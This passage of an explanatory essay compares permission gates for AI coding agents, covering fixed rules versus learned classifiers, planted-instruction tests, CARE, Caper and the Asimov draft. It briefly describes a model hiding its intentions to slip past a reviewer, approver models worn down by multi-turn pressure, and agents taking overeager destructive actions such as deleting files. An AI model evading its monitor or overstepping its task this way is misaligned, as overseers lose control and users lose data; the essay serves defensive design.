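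A good result can also come from the agent rather than the gate. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested planted instructions against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But even with every permission check bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so we can learn little from this test about how much protection the gate adds. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

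### Fixed prohibitions first, a model for the rest

A system can combine fixed rules with a learned gate so that the model never weakens the rules. Let $A_F$ be the calls that the fixed rules admit and $A_L$ those that the learned gate admits. If a call needs both approvals, the calls that run are

$$A_F \cap A_L \subseteq A_F.$$

However badly the learned gate performs, no call outside $A_F$ runs. If the learned gate could overrule a fixed prohibition, the bound would disappear.

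The following designs divide the work differently.

| Design | What fixed code settles | What the model judges | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Permission rules and exempt actions | Most remaining calls | User's messages and tool calls |
| Codex's Auto-review | Sandbox limits and command rules | Requests to leave the sandbox | The action, the user's intent and the environment |
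| CARE | Clearly safe or dangerous commands | Borderline commands | The command and evidence about it |
| Asimov draft | A list of forbidden patterns | Every other call | The call and written rules |

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that Claude Code applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before the classifier. An organisation can also write prohibitions into the classifier's policy, but a developer's exception can override some of these, and Anthropic warns that the result is "not a hard policy boundary". A stricter category covers actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, but the classifier still has to recognise them. An organisation that wants to rule out a tool altogether should use an administrator's deny rule.

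Codex gives its reviewer model fewer decisions because ordinary commands run inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay in the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

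The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users do, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor judgement. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security. The reviewer also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

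*CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how much a model adds to fixed checks. Its code scores a shell command by its structure, the program it calls, the files it touches and known dangerous patterns. The code allows commands with low scores and refuses those with high scores. Of the commands in between, it refuses those with strong evidence against them and sends the rest to a model. On the main test, the full system reached an F1 score of 85.64%, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The score was 84.99% when the code blocked every borderline command instead of using the model.

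CARE's model added little here, but it can't check what the user meant because CARE doesn't receive the user's request. These results therefore don't settle how useful a model would be for judging intent.

A model that reads the request may still lack the facts it needs to judge a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a program that also destroys a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command. When an approver model read the full conversation, harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

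Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox without network access and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With this report, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. The shop could use the method for scripts that edit local files, but not for emails or refunds, which it can't take back.

### The Asimov draft

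The *Asimov Safety Architecture* goes further and requires both a fixed gate and a learned one. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. It expired on 28 September 2026, and its opening says to cite it only as "work in progress".

*The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents* (Baysal, 2026) proposes checking each action first against a list of forbidden patterns and then with a separate judge model. The judge sees only the proposed action and the operator's rules, never the conversation. If either check malfunctions, the system blocks the action. Baysal reports that models responsible for enforcing their own rules gave way under pressure, permitting by the fifteenth turn what they had refused at the third. He presents these observations as the reason for his design, not as a formal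 study.

Hiding the conversation prevents a user from wearing the judge down over many turns, but the judge then can't see what the user asked for. It would receive the same request to delete 60 files whether the employee had named each file or had only said "clear out the old complaints".

The draft ranks rules in four layers: base laws, security, operational limits and behaviour such as being helpful. Baysal states that the higher-priority layer always takes precedence, but in his algorithm a denial at any layer blocks the action, so changing the order would affect only the reason for the refusal. The judge also receives the layers in its prompt, which makes them a prompted priority. Only one of the two gates, the list of forbidden patterns, is fixed code.

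Baysal argues that purely fixed systems have permanent blind spots because a list of forbidden patterns misses every attack that nobody thought to include. This is a good argument against relying on such a list. It applies less to a gate like Cedar, which blocks any call that isn't explicitly permitted and so refuses calls that nobody foresaw.

### Should a model make the decision at all?

Microsoft takes the opposite position for its agent governance toolkit. *ADR 0004* (2026), a record of the design decision, excludes language models from the step that allows or denies an action. Fixed rules give the same answer each time, which makes them easier to test and audit. They also keep working when a model is unavailable, and need little enough computation to check before every action. Microsoft accepts that judgements about open text must then happen elsewhere, such as when people write the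 policies or review what a trial policy would have blocked.

These are strong reasons to use fixed code for any limit it can express. The shop doesn't need a model to check whether 740 is more than 500. But if no model decides the employee's request, the default still has to refuse it, allow it or send it to a person, who may approve it without reading it.

Whether a learned gate improves safety therefore depends on what it replaces. A gate that misses 17% of overeager actions is still an improvement for a team that previously let every unlisted call run, but it may be worse than having a person carefully check each call. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

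People may review better when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They clearly don't approve plans by reflex, but this doesn't prove that they are looking for danger, since some may prefer a different plan.

For the complaint files, the shop could add a fixed rule that holds any deletion of more than ten files until the employee approves it. The approval prompt should list the files and offer to archive them instead, because she couldn't tell from "Allow this command?" how the agent had understood her. A learned gate could review smaller deletions, provided that the shop keeps copies so that somebody can restore the files if the gate misreads what she meant.
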